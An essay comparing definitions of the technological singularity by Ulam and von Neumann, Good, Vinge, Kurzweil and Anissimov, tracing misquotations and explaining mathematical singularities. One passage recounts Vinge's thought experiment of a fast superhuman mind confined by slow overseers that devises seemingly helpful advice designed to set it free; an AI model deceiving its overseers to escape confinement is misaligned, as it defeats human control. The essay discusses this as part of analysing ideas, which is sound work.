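# Defining the technological singularity: von Neumann, Vinge, Kurzweil and Anissimov compared

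## Where the word "singularity" comes from and who applied it to technology

The technological singularity is a supposed future point or period at which technological progress changes human life beyond recognition. Writers have applied the word to technology since at least 1958 without agreeing on what would count as one. Some mean a stretch of very fast progress, some mean the arrival of a mind more intelligent than any human's, and others mean a date beyond which people living earlier cannot predict what will happen. These need not occur together, though many writers assume they would. For instance, progress in industry and medicine could accelerate for decades under human direction without any superhuman mind.

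The word's loose meaning matters more now that prominent people say the singularity has arrived. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined the word as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the singularity was here. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) uses the word to mean AI systems drastically raising the pace of science and technology. In December Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", placing it in the future again. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, described it as a turning point where AI advances too fast for humans to control or understand, and added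 that there is no agreed measurable threshold. Whether Altman changed his mind between July and December, and whether he and Clark agree, depends on what each of them meant by the word.

The futurist George Dvorsky wrote that there are nearly as many definitions of the singularity as there are people willing to talk about it. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, lists sixteen, beginning with a magazine editor's 1847 worries about a mechanical calculator, and leaves the seventeenth for the reader to supply. Wood (2023), who sets out to clear up the confusion, complains that people use the phrase in several ways. He takes it to mean the anticipated creation of artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.

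John von Neumann, Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and Michael Anissimov are among the people who have given the word "singularity" a meaning. It already had exact meanings in mathematics and physics, and much of the later trouble comes from what people borrowed from those fields and what they left out.

### The mathematical and physical meanings

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or otherwise stops behaving smoothly. The standard example is 1/x. Its value is 10 at x = 0.1, 100 at x = 0.01 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. Other singularities involve nothing infinite, such as a sharp corner in a graph, where the curve has an ordinary height but no single slope.

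Templeton (2004), in *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, traces the technological metaphor to two features of 1/x. The function climbs ever more steeply as x nears zero, and one cannot extrapolate through the point where it is undefined. Templeton also describes the climb as exponential, a common mistake that causes confusion later on.

Exponential growth is growth by a fixed percentage per unit of time. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a $100 account that earns 1% a year. It holds $101 after one year and $102.01 after two, and it doubles in about 70 years. Each year's addition is bigger than the last, but the balance is finite on every date. Felten compares this with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computers double in speed and capacity every 18 months. That is about 60% a year, which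 multiplies capacity roughly ten billion times over fifty years. This growth is remarkably fast, but its curve has the same shape as the bank account's, and no date on it is special. A formula that reaches infinity at a finite date has to grow faster than exponentially. Hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate rises with size, is one example. Felten is sceptical of the singularity and knows of no theoretical reason to expect machine intelligence to grow this way.

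Some people conclude that the word should be dropped. In Gizmodo's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*, one participant in a discussion insists that "singularity" means "a divide by zero" and that anyone who is not talking about infinities should stop using it. This is a fair point about mathematics, but it matters little to people who use the word only as a metaphor, and the more popular metaphor comes from physics.

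A black hole is a region of space whose gravity is so strong that not even light can leave it. At its centre is the singularity, where Einstein's theory of gravity predicts infinite density and infinite curvature of space and time, and its equations stop giving usable answers. The event horizon is the boundary around this region. Nothing can get out from inside it, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there. Nothing need become infinite at the horizon, and according to the theory, a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual while crossing it.

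Writers on technology often use the word "singularity" for something closer to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which nobody outside can see. Felten's Princeton CITP post reports that people see the singularity as a "cultural event horizon", past which humanity becomes something nobody can hope to predict. Dvorsky calls it a "social event horizon". Clark titled the IMF speech "Inside the Event Horizon" but forecast faster science, great wealth and great danger, which is more than anyone could see past an event horizon. Other accounts do not clearly separate the horizon from the singularity at the centre. *Accelerating into the singularity* (Carrigan, 2018) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who describes a singularity in physics as a place where mathematics breaks down "and our capacity for comprehension along with it". Shanahan then applies the idea to history,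 supposing that exponential progress might bring human affairs as we understand them to an end. That might happen, but the mathematics of exponential growth would not break down at any point.

Comparing the technological singularity to the centre of a black hole makes a different claim from comparing it to the event horizon. General relativity fails at the centre for everybody, whereas the horizon blocks the view only for those outside it. If history has something like a horizon ahead, people alive today cannot see past it, but people born afterwards may find their own world quite intelligible and may not even be sure when the crossing happened.

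Templeton has this second kind of case in mind and gives the origin of language as an example. No explanation could have let humans without speech appreciate poetry, but nobody could identify the second at which speech capable of Shakespeare began. Because the change was continuous, Templeton thought "singularity" was the wrong word for people who know the mathematics and would mean little to anyone else. "Blind corner" seemed closer. Readers of the post suggested "the Spike" and "technological phase change", but one of them, Brian Atkins, defended "singularity". Atkins argued that if a machine improved itself fast enough, people could look back and name the few days in which everything changed, which would bring the word very close to its mathematical roots. The two disagreed about how the future will go at least as much as about vocabulary.

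### Greater-than-human intelligence and Good's argument

The idea of a rapidly improving machine, which Atkins describes, is older than the current use of the word "singularity". Greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge also calls "superhuman", means any mind, artificial, biological or a combination of the two, that clearly exceeds the ablest humans. The best-known argument about what would follow from such a mind is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). I. J. Good was a British mathematician and statistician, then at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. He based the paper on talks from 1962 and 1963 and published it in *Advances in Computers*, a series of technical surveys.

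Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and better ones than itself. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Danaylov ends the quotation just before that condition, so it omits Good's warning and reads as a promise.

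Good's argument rests mostly on his definition. If people built the first machine, and it surpasses people at everything including design, then it can improve on what they built. But for an explosion, each new machine must add enough to keep the process going, and Good gives no reason in this passage why the gains would not shrink as the easy improvements run out. He also doesn't say how fast the process would be, so an explosion in his sense might take a weekend or a century.

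Good answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be a poor investment. But he thought it "fairly probable" that, if engineers could build one at all, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one, and that Bowden had overlooked what would come after that. Good was less sure that the result would be good for people than the word "unquestionably" might suggest. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or might make it redundant. He declined to guess the principles on which the later machines would work.

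Good did not use the word "singularity". Others introduced it later, and the idea of a singularity has since merged with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. For example, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, which is Good's idea. Someone can still hold one idea without the other, by expecting an intelligence explosion with foreseeable results, or a radical change in human life that is not caused by an ultraintelligent machine.

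### The four authors

John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-American mathematician who did founding work in quantum theory, game theory and computing, and ended his career on the US Atomic Energy Commission. The definition attributed to him comes from one sentence in *John von Neumann* (Ulam 1958), a memorial article in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, a friend of 25 years, recalled one of their conversations.

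Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, wrote about the singularity in a magazine column in 1983 and argued for the idea at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists the column as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity".

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who later took a senior engineering post at Google, published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. The book reached far more people than earlier work on the singularity, and *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* gives Kurzweil and the book most of the credit for popularizing the idea.

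Michael Anissimov is by far the least known of the four. He was a science writer and the media director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that researched safe artificial intelligence. He started the blog *Accelerating Future* in 2006, and it had drawn more than six million visits by mid-2010, according to *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise* (Danaylov, 2010). He is included here because he argued about the definition itself. By the late 2000s people were also using the word for life extension, nanotechnology and general optimism about gadgets, and he wanted to return it to what he took to be its original, narrower sense. He also had a professional interest, since the word was in his employer's name. *Singularity Defined and Refined* reports his view that people should keep to the "original documents", and objects that such "biblical immutability" fits poorly with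 the openness of intelligence. Readers can check his claim about the original meaning against the earlier texts.

The texts appeared in this order:

- 1958: Ulam publishes the memorial article on von Neumann, for mathematicians.
- 1965: Good publishes the argument for an intelligence explosion, for computer scientists.
- January 1983: Vinge writes the opinion column in *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction.
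- March 1993: Vinge presents the longer essay at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. A slightly changed version runs in *Whole Earth Review* that winter.
- 2005: Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*, for general readers.
- About 2009: Anissimov defends the narrow definition in a post titled "Why Confuse or Dilute a Perfectly Good Concept".

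Who first applied the word "singularity" to technology depends on how it is defined. Templeton credits Vinge with coining the term, but Ulam had used the word in print, in a sentence about technology, 25 years before Vinge's *Omni* column. Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, claims more carefully that the word first appeared in its contemporary technological sense in that column. In his 1993 essay, Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence, remarks that von Neumann appears to have been thinking of "normal progress" rather than superhuman intellect, and then quotes Good's argument.

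## Von Neumann: an end to human affairs as we know them

Von Neumann's definition comes from a single sentence in Ulam's memorial article for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. In it, Ulam recalls a conversation but does not say when it took place.

The famous sentence comes in a few pages on von Neumann's character, among remarks about his love of gossip and his skill at chairing committees, and just before a paragraph on his sense of humour. Ulam has just explained that von Neumann thought people judge mathematics partly by its beauty, and feared that society might come to value abstract science less. He quotes von Neumann: "The interests of humanity may change", and "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future." Ulam then recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and about changes in how people live. This, he writes,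 "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue."

Ulam put quotation marks around the remark about humanity's interests but not around the sentence about a singularity, which is a paraphrase. He does not make clear whether he or von Neumann drew the conclusion, and the word "singularity" may also have been Ulam's. In a version of the 1993 essay titled *Technological Singularity*, Vinge acknowledges that Ulam "paraphrased" von Neumann but also writes that "Von Neumann even uses the term singularity", which nobody can know from a paraphrase.

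Ulam wrote the first draft within eleven months of von Neumann's death. On 30 December 1957 he sent it to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor (letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). Ulam apologised that he had written it "in haste" and asked what to add or omit. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. Ulam revised other phrases before publication but kept the sentence about the singularity as it was.

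### What the sentence claims

Ulam mentions changes in technology and in how people live, but he describes only the first as "ever accelerating". He doesn't single out any technology, so jet travel, antibiotics and hydrogen bombs would all count.

Ulam then writes that this "gives the appearance of approaching" a singularity, which is a weaker claim than saying that one is coming. A reader in 1958 could have agreed with his sentence and still expected progress to level off before reaching a singularity.

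The strongest part is the end, where human affairs "could not continue". Poundstone takes this as a hint of catastrophe, writing in *The doomsday calculation* (Poundstone 2019) that the singularity "could be another name for doomsday". But he leaves out "as we know them" when he quotes the line as "beyond which human affairs…could not continue". With those words restored, human extinction is only one possibility. When farming spread, the affairs of hunter-gatherers, as they knew them, could not continue in most places, but there were far more people afterwards than before.

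Keeping to Ulam's words, we can therefore roughly define a singularity as a point in history that accelerating technology and changing ways of life seem to be approaching, and after which human affairs cannot go on in their present form.

As Vinge noticed, this definition does not involve machines smarter than people. The omission is striking because von Neumann helped found computing and spent his last years on a theory of automata. Ulam describes that work elsewhere in the article but does not connect it to this conversation. He also gives no date and does not explain why progress accelerates or why acceleration should end anything.

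Von Neumann also makes no claim about what people can know. Present human affairs could end even if people could predict what would follow. When engineers dam a valley, for example, village life there cannot continue, but everyone can foresee the lake that will replace it.

### Essential singularities

"Essential" may be an ordinary adjective here, meaning roughly "fundamental". But "essential singularity" is also a technical term from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, and Ulam was a mathematician writing about another mathematician for a mathematical journal. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. One can picture it as a point on a map, a units east and b units north of zero. On the ordinary number line, one can approach zero only from the left or the right, but on this map one can approach it from any direction.

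Consider the functions 1/z and e^(1/z), where e is about 2.718. Neither has a value at z = 0. Close to zero, 1/z behaves simply: like 1/x on the number line, it grows without limit, and it does so equally fast from every direction. Mathematicians call this kind of singularity a pole. The behaviour of e^(1/z) depends on the direction of approach:

- From the east, it explodes. At z = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and at z = 0.01 it is a number with 44 digits.
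- From the west, it shrinks towards zero. At z = −0.1 it is already below 0.00005.
- From the north or south, its size stays at exactly 1 while its value runs round and round a circle, ever faster.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Essential singular point* defines an essential singularity as a point where a function has no limit, finite or infinite, as z approaches it.

The function also takes almost every value near zero. For example, e^(1/z) equals 5 whenever z = 1/(ln 5 + 2πik), where ln 5 is about 1.61 and k is any whole number. The distance from zero is 0.62 for k = 0, 0.15 for k = 1 and 0.00016 for k = 1,000, and infinitely many of these points lie arbitrarily close to zero. The same is true for every other value except zero, which no power of e equals. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Picard theorem* gives the general result that in any region around an essential singularity, however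 small, the function takes every finite value with at most one exception.

A pole is simpler because multiplying by a power of z removes it. For example, multiplying 1/z by z gives 1. But e^(1/z) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³) + …, so multiplying it by any power of z still leaves infinitely many terms with z in the denominator.

If Ulam meant the technical term, he was comparing history to a function that could take almost any value near the singularity, unlike one with a pole, which is certain to be enormous nearby. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder favours a similar reading in Backreaction's *What is a singularity?* (2014), arguing that "essential" is not a filler word and that von Neumann seems to have meant a breakdown of predictability. Hossenfelder's example is e^(−1/x), which sinks to zero, along with all its rates of change, as x falls towards zero. The lecture notes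 *MMII/Singularities* discuss a close relative, e^(−1/x²), which does this from both sides. Someone at x = 0 who knew the function's value and all its rates of change there would see only zeros and naturally forecast a flat line forever, but by x = 1 the function has climbed to 0.37.

Hossenfelder's function shows well how a forecast can fail despite perfect information about the present. But it fits Ulam's sentence badly, because he describes ever faster change on the way to the singularity, while her function almost stops changing.

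The next page of the article has better evidence for a technical reading. Ulam recalls that von Neumann liked to comment on history and society "with a mathematician's formulation", in jokes that often only mathematicians could appreciate. He also writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function from a region where it is known into one where it is not. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Isolated singular point*, the method can go around such a point but cannot reach it. If forecasting resembles analytic continuation, a forecast has to stop at a singularity, because history runs along a single line of dates and there is no way around. Ulam changed "analytic prolongation" in the draft to the usual English term, so he was taking some care over the mathematical vocabulary in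 these pages.

However, Ulam never connects the two passages, and "essential" makes sense as plain English. The technical reading is possible, but nobody has established it.

### "Can We Survive Technology?"

Von Neumann's own writing is a better guide to what worried him. In June 1955, less than two years before he died, *Fortune* published his essay *Can We Survive Technology?* (von Neumann 1955). The essay looks 25 years ahead because, according to The Free Press, the magazine had asked prominent people to imagine America in 1980. Most of the contributors were cheerful, but von Neumann wrote that the world was in "a rapidly maturing crisis".

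Von Neumann's argument starts from the industrial revolution, which had brought more energy, better means of control and faster communications, each of which made the other two more effective. He thought that people had mostly used faster machines to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits still limited how fast they could act. Businesses, states and wars therefore came to cover more of the earth. The tensions that technology created were bearable as long as there was somewhere left to expand. By 1955 there was almost nowhere left, and von Neumann wrote that "literally and figuratively, we are running out of room."

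Von Neumann saw the effects of technological progress first in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to defend themselves, and nuclear weapons left too little time for any defence. Soon, he thought, existing nations would be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900. He expected deliberate control of the climate to come next, within a few decades, perhaps by spreading a microscopic dark layer over polar ice to melt it. Climate control would bind the affairs of all nations together more tightly than the threat of nuclear war had, because interference in one region would change the weather in others. He thought banning dangerous technologies would not work because they were too closely related to useful ones. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and the only safety lay in good judgement from day to day.

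Much of this essay agrees with Ulam's report, so von Neumann plausibly said something like what Ulam remembered. Von Neumann blames the crisis on the speed of progress and on "the probable further acceleration thereof". He thinks the political arrangements of his time cannot last and that nobody can say what will replace them.

The essay supports the idea of a singularity less well. The word does not appear in it, and the crisis it describes comes from growth reaching a fixed limit, the size of the earth. This would happen eventually even if progress were slow and steady, and acceleration only makes it happen sooner. The crisis would end a world of separate nations that can each look after their own defence, which is much narrower than ending "human affairs". Von Neumann is also more hopeful than Ulam's sentence might suggest. He ends by observing that humanity has faced similar tests before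 and "seems to have a congenital ability to come through".

Von Neumann makes modest claims about computers. He describes machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes that make only a few errors a day or week, and expects people to use them to run factories and for economic planning. He does not suggest that they will outthink anybody, and his argument about the size of the earth depends on human beings remaining the slow part of the system.

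Von Neumann goes further on prediction than Ulam's sentence does. He writes that experience shows the political and social effects of new technology are "not a priori predictable" and that most people's first guesses are wrong. Because that experience includes technological changes smaller than those he expected, his claim applies to 1855 as much as to 1955 and does not set a date after which prediction fails. He did forecast the technology itself. He thought that within a few decades energy might be as free as air and intervention in the climate would probably have begun on a vast scale, but neither had happened by 1980.

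Ulam found von Neumann's forecasts of the Second World War "amazingly correct", but von Neumann then wrongly thought that another calamity was extremely likely almost at once. Ulam suspected that his friend viewed history too rationally, perhaps because of his work on game theory, the mathematics of strategy. Von Neumann's fears give Poundstone's talk of doomsday some support that Ulam's sentence alone does not provide.

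### How later writers changed the remark

Many people now treat the sentence as von Neumann's own. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, points out that *Forbes* credited it to von Neumann in 1958, a year after he died. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* gives 1958 as the date of the conversation. These mistakes are fairly harmless, but two other changes have affected what people think von Neumann believed.

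Von Neumann may never have used one phrase attributed to him, which defines the singularity as the moment beyond which technological progress will become "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". Danaylov's list of definitions, first posted in 2012 and last modified in 2024, gives the phrase after Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's "alleged definition", without a source. *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* (Socrates 2025), a post on the same website, omits the qualification and calls the phrase "von Neumann's own working definition", again without a source. The consultancy Global Advisors (2026) writes that von Neumann "later described" the singularity in this way, which suggests that he returned to the subject and refined his view.

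The phrase appears in neither Ulam's account of the conversation nor the 1955 essay. Unless someone finds an original source, there is no good reason to attribute it to von Neumann. Ulam wrote about whether human affairs could continue, whereas the phrase is about whether people could understand what was happening. Anyone who relies on it will conclude that von Neumann defined the singularity as a limit to understanding, and that Vinge's later claims about an unknowable future go back to him. Socrates does so, writing that von Neumann's idea was about "the end of predictability itself".

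The other change is in the best-known book on the subject. Kurzweil (2005), in *The singularity is near*, quotes Ulam's sentence but replaces the words "and changes in the mode of human life", which follow "technology", with an ellipsis. This removes society from the remark and leaves only technology, which suits Kurzweil's definition of the singularity by the pace of technological change. Danaylov and *QuickStudy* omit the same words.

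Kurzweil then finds two ideas in von Neumann's remark, acceleration and singularity. The first, he writes, is that "human progress is exponential", and the second is that exponential growth starts almost unnoticeably and then turns explosive. But Ulam wrote only "accelerating", and many things accelerate without growing exponentially. A stone dropped from a tower falls about 5 metres in the first second, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. It keeps speeding up, but the total distance it has fallen grows by 300% in the next second and by only 125% in the one after, whereas exponential growth needs a fixed percentage. Kurzweil's account of "singularity" is harder to defend, because he explains the most distinctive word in the remark as exponential growth, which has no singularity at any date.

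Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* likewise presents the essence of von Neumann's observation as the idea that better technology speeds up the development of more technology. Ulam does not report this mechanism. Von Neumann's 1955 essay describes something close to it, with advances in energy, control and communications strengthening one another. The idea is therefore a fair guess at his views, but it does not accurately describe the conversation Ulam reported.

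Kurzweil's explanation also has some basis. Von Neumann once described an exponential trend, in a piece on atomic defence from his time at the Atomic Energy Commission. He estimated that the total capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, and called the resulting thousandfold increase in ten years "astounding". But he did not extend the estimate to technology in general or to human progress.

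## Vinge: the creation of greater-than-human intelligence

Ulam's sentence leaves open what would end human affairs as we know them. Vernor Vinge proposed a cause in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, where he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history would then reach "a kind of singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reprints the passage, along with a 2001 interview in which Vinge recalled that the idea came to him on a scientific panel in 1982. It struck him that once the "creative impetus" no longer came from people, what followed would be "in some sense unknowable".

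In the column, Vinge calls this change "impenetrable" and compares it to the "knotted space-time" at the centre of a black hole. The comparison is a little loose, because he seems to have been thinking mainly of how the event horizon blocks the view from outside. He writes that the world will "pass far beyond our understanding" but does not suggest that anything becomes infinite.

Vinge's other evidence came from writing fiction. Novelists can describe a starship without knowing how to build one, but to write a character far cleverer than any human, they have to think of the clever things the character does. Vinge thought this had made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. Writers who wanted to look more than a century ahead needed "a nuclear war in between" to keep the world intelligible. Ten years later he described the problem as "an opaque wall across the future".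 Writers had once placed superhuman beings millions of years away, but now even an empire of planets seemed to lie beyond the wall. Reason's *Superhuman Imagination* reports that many leading writers had become unwilling to speculate more than 20 years ahead.

The novelists' trouble shows that greater-than-human minds are hard to imagine, but it is poor evidence that such minds will exist. Vinge argued in his 1993 essay that they would.

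### The argument of 1993

"The Coming Technological Singularity" opens with the claim that the world is on the edge of a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". Vinge gives the cause as the creation, by technology, of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Technology produces a mind that exceeds the human one. Vinge's main evidence is that computer hardware had improved on a steady curve for decades. He also thinks that if engineers can build a machine equal to a human, they can build a better one shortly afterwards.
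2. This mind takes over the work of making progress, which becomes much faster.
3. Part of that work is the creation of still more intelligent minds, and these arrive "on a still-shorter time scale".
4. People's existing ways of making sense of the world stop working. At this point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

The third step is Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge explains the increase in speed with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die, which is slow. Humans can instead imagine what would happen, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argues that a machine running such simulations much faster still would leave the human past as far behind as humans left the lower animals.

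The analogy gives one good precedent for a jump in the speed of problem-solving. It is less help with the third step, where Vinge writes only that there "seems no reason" why progress would not include the creation of better minds. He also doesn't estimate how quickly the intervals between generations would shrink, which determines whether the total time has a limit. If the first generation of machines takes two years to design the next, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the total (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) never exceeds four years, however many generations there are. If the intervals are instead two years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on, they still keep shrinking, but more than ten years pass before the hundredth generation arrives, and the total grows without limit.

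In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, a set of slides on why he chose the word, Vinge (2005) explains that a mathematical singularity is a place where "some regularity property is lost" and that nothing there need become infinite. A sharp corner in a graph would qualify, so Vinge was not relying on the first kind of series. From physics he takes the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before. This claim is milder than the one in *Omni*, since something can be less knowable without being impenetrable.

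### Four routes

Vinge lists four ways in which science might produce a greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
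- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first involves AI alone. In the others, humans make up part or all of the greater mind. Vinge called the improvement of people through networks and interfaces "Intelligence Amplification", and he thought it very likely to be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". The idea had interested him for decades. The hero of his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is a chimpanzee whom experimenters have raised to human intelligence.

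In 1993 he proposed several projects of this kind, such as letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. He thought the internet was advancing fastest and might bring about the singularity before anything else did. He had hoped this approach would also be safer, but he was not convinced. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that humans carry millions of years of evolved aggression, which a mind built from scratch might lack.

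Vinge's later restatements describe much the same outcome and keep the human routes to it, although the list of routes changes. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he defines the singularity as the point at which people "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". His essay in *The Singularity* (2008), a special report of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, adds a fifth route that he called Digital Gaia, in which the world's network of embedded microprocessors becomes a superhuman being. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) leaves biological enhancement off the list.

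Vinge thought the number of routes was one of the strongest reasons to expect a singularity, because if one failed, the others could continue. This argument would be more persuasive if the routes were independent. But he wrote in 1993 that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and in a later addition, printed in *Technological Singularity*, he conceded that biology also depends on it indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four could stall.

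Vinge did not always mention the human routes. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University quotes, he describes his vision as "very narrow": if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is only a small leap to smarter machines, "and that's it". Someone who read only this interview could reasonably conclude that his singularity was about machines.

### Why "superhumanity is the essence"

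Vinge remarks that von Neumann was thinking only of "normal progress" and adds, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without superhumanity, he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Here Vinge refers to Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist who had predicted the end of progress in his 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age*. Vinge returns to this future later in the essay, when he considers how the singularity might fail to happen. In that scenario, hardware becomes very powerful but stops improving because people cannot automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and no superhuman intelligence emerges. People would probably regard the result as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress. Stent himself wrote that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his projections.

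Vinge did not think that technology would keep accelerating indefinitely under human direction. In his 2007 talk he cites "Edelson's law", a half-serious rule that the number of important insights people fail to make grows exponentially. He attributes this to technology moving faster than "merely human minds" can follow. Knowledge would accumulate, but nobody would have the time or ability to use most of it. Greater-than-human intelligence matters to his definition partly because it would remove this limit.

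Vinge differs from von Neumann mainly in requiring greater-than-human intelligence. Suppose that over thirty years human scientists abolished ageing and made energy free, changing families, careers and governments beyond recognition. Ulam's sentence would fit well, because human affairs as people had known them would not have continued. For Vinge this would not be a singularity, because humans would still be the most intelligent beings.

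Vinge sometimes made the two views sound closer than they are. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he says that von Neumann also expected progress to make the situation "unknowable", and that they differed only about the reason. But Ulam's sentence contains no claim about what people can know. In the slides for his September 2005 talk, Vinge again cites Ulam's article, this time for the idea that progress may become "incomprehensibly complex and rapid", which closely resembles the unsourced phrase "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". Vinge did not present his summary as a quotation, but somebody may later have mistaken a summary like it for von Neumann's own words, though nobody has traced how it happened. Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, likewise credits von Neumann with foreseeing "unintelligible progress", and dates this to the 1940s, though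 Ulam gave no date.

### Faster minds and better minds

A mind could exceed the human one simply by working faster. Vinge considers this possibility in reply to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for work on nanotechnology, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for them. He argues that over several years of their own time, prisoners could surely devise "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

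Vinge calls a human-equivalent mind running at a higher speed "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. He finds it hard to say precisely what, so he offers an example: "Imagine running a dog mind at very high speed." At a million times the normal rate, the dog would live through a thousand years in about nine hours. Vinge doubts that this experience would produce a single human insight, although he allows that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might make a difference.

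The example shows that speed cannot make up for every lack of ability. Its implications for people are less clear, because humans write things down, teach one another and correct old mistakes, so a thousand years of human life can produce ideas that nobody had at the start. A sped-up human, or especially a community of them, might get much further than a sped-up dog.

Vinge's case for faster progress needs only weak superhumanity, because the analogy with evolution is about running simulations more quickly. He relies mostly on strong superhumanity to argue that the future will be strange. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves, so that the idea of a separate self would no longer apply to them.

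It is less clear whether weak superhumanity is enough for a singularity. The name suggests that it is, but the 2007 wording seems to require more, because creatures must surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. An ordinary poet running a million times faster could write more in an afternoon than Shakespeare did in his lifetime without writing anything as good.

Vinge never set a test for when a mind has passed the human level. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test in 1993, but he did not think the singularity had happened. His 2005 wording at least fixes the standard of comparison as the creativity and intellect of "present-day humans", so people do not raise the standard by enhancing themselves.

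### The predictions attached to the definition

Vinge defines the singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He also made several predictions about it, but most of them could turn out wrong without affecting his definition.

The best-known part of Vinge's claim is its date. In 1993 he wrote that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, which means by 2023. He then recalled Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. To fix the deadline, he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He kept to this window in his 2003 additions to the essay and in a 2010 talk. He died in 2024, six years before the window closes. If 2030 passes without a greater-than-human mind, Vinge will have been wrong about the timing, but it will still be clear what event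 he meant.

Vinge was less certain that a singularity would happen at all than the date might suggest. He wrote in the 1993 essay that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because automation brings such large military and economic advantages that a country which banned it would merely ensure that someone else got there first. But this argument applies only if a singularity is possible, and Vinge took doubts about that seriously. At a 1992 workshop, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do much more than people generally believe, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak.

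By 2003 Vinge thought software was a stronger objection to the singularity than hardware. In *Technological Singularity* he offers a "semi-whimsical" law that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's. If a thousandfold improvement in hardware raised the software's score by 3 points, a millionfold improvement would raise it by only 6. Exponential progress in hardware would then produce only slow, steady progress in what computers can do. Vinge devoted his 2007 talk to futures without a singularity, though he still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

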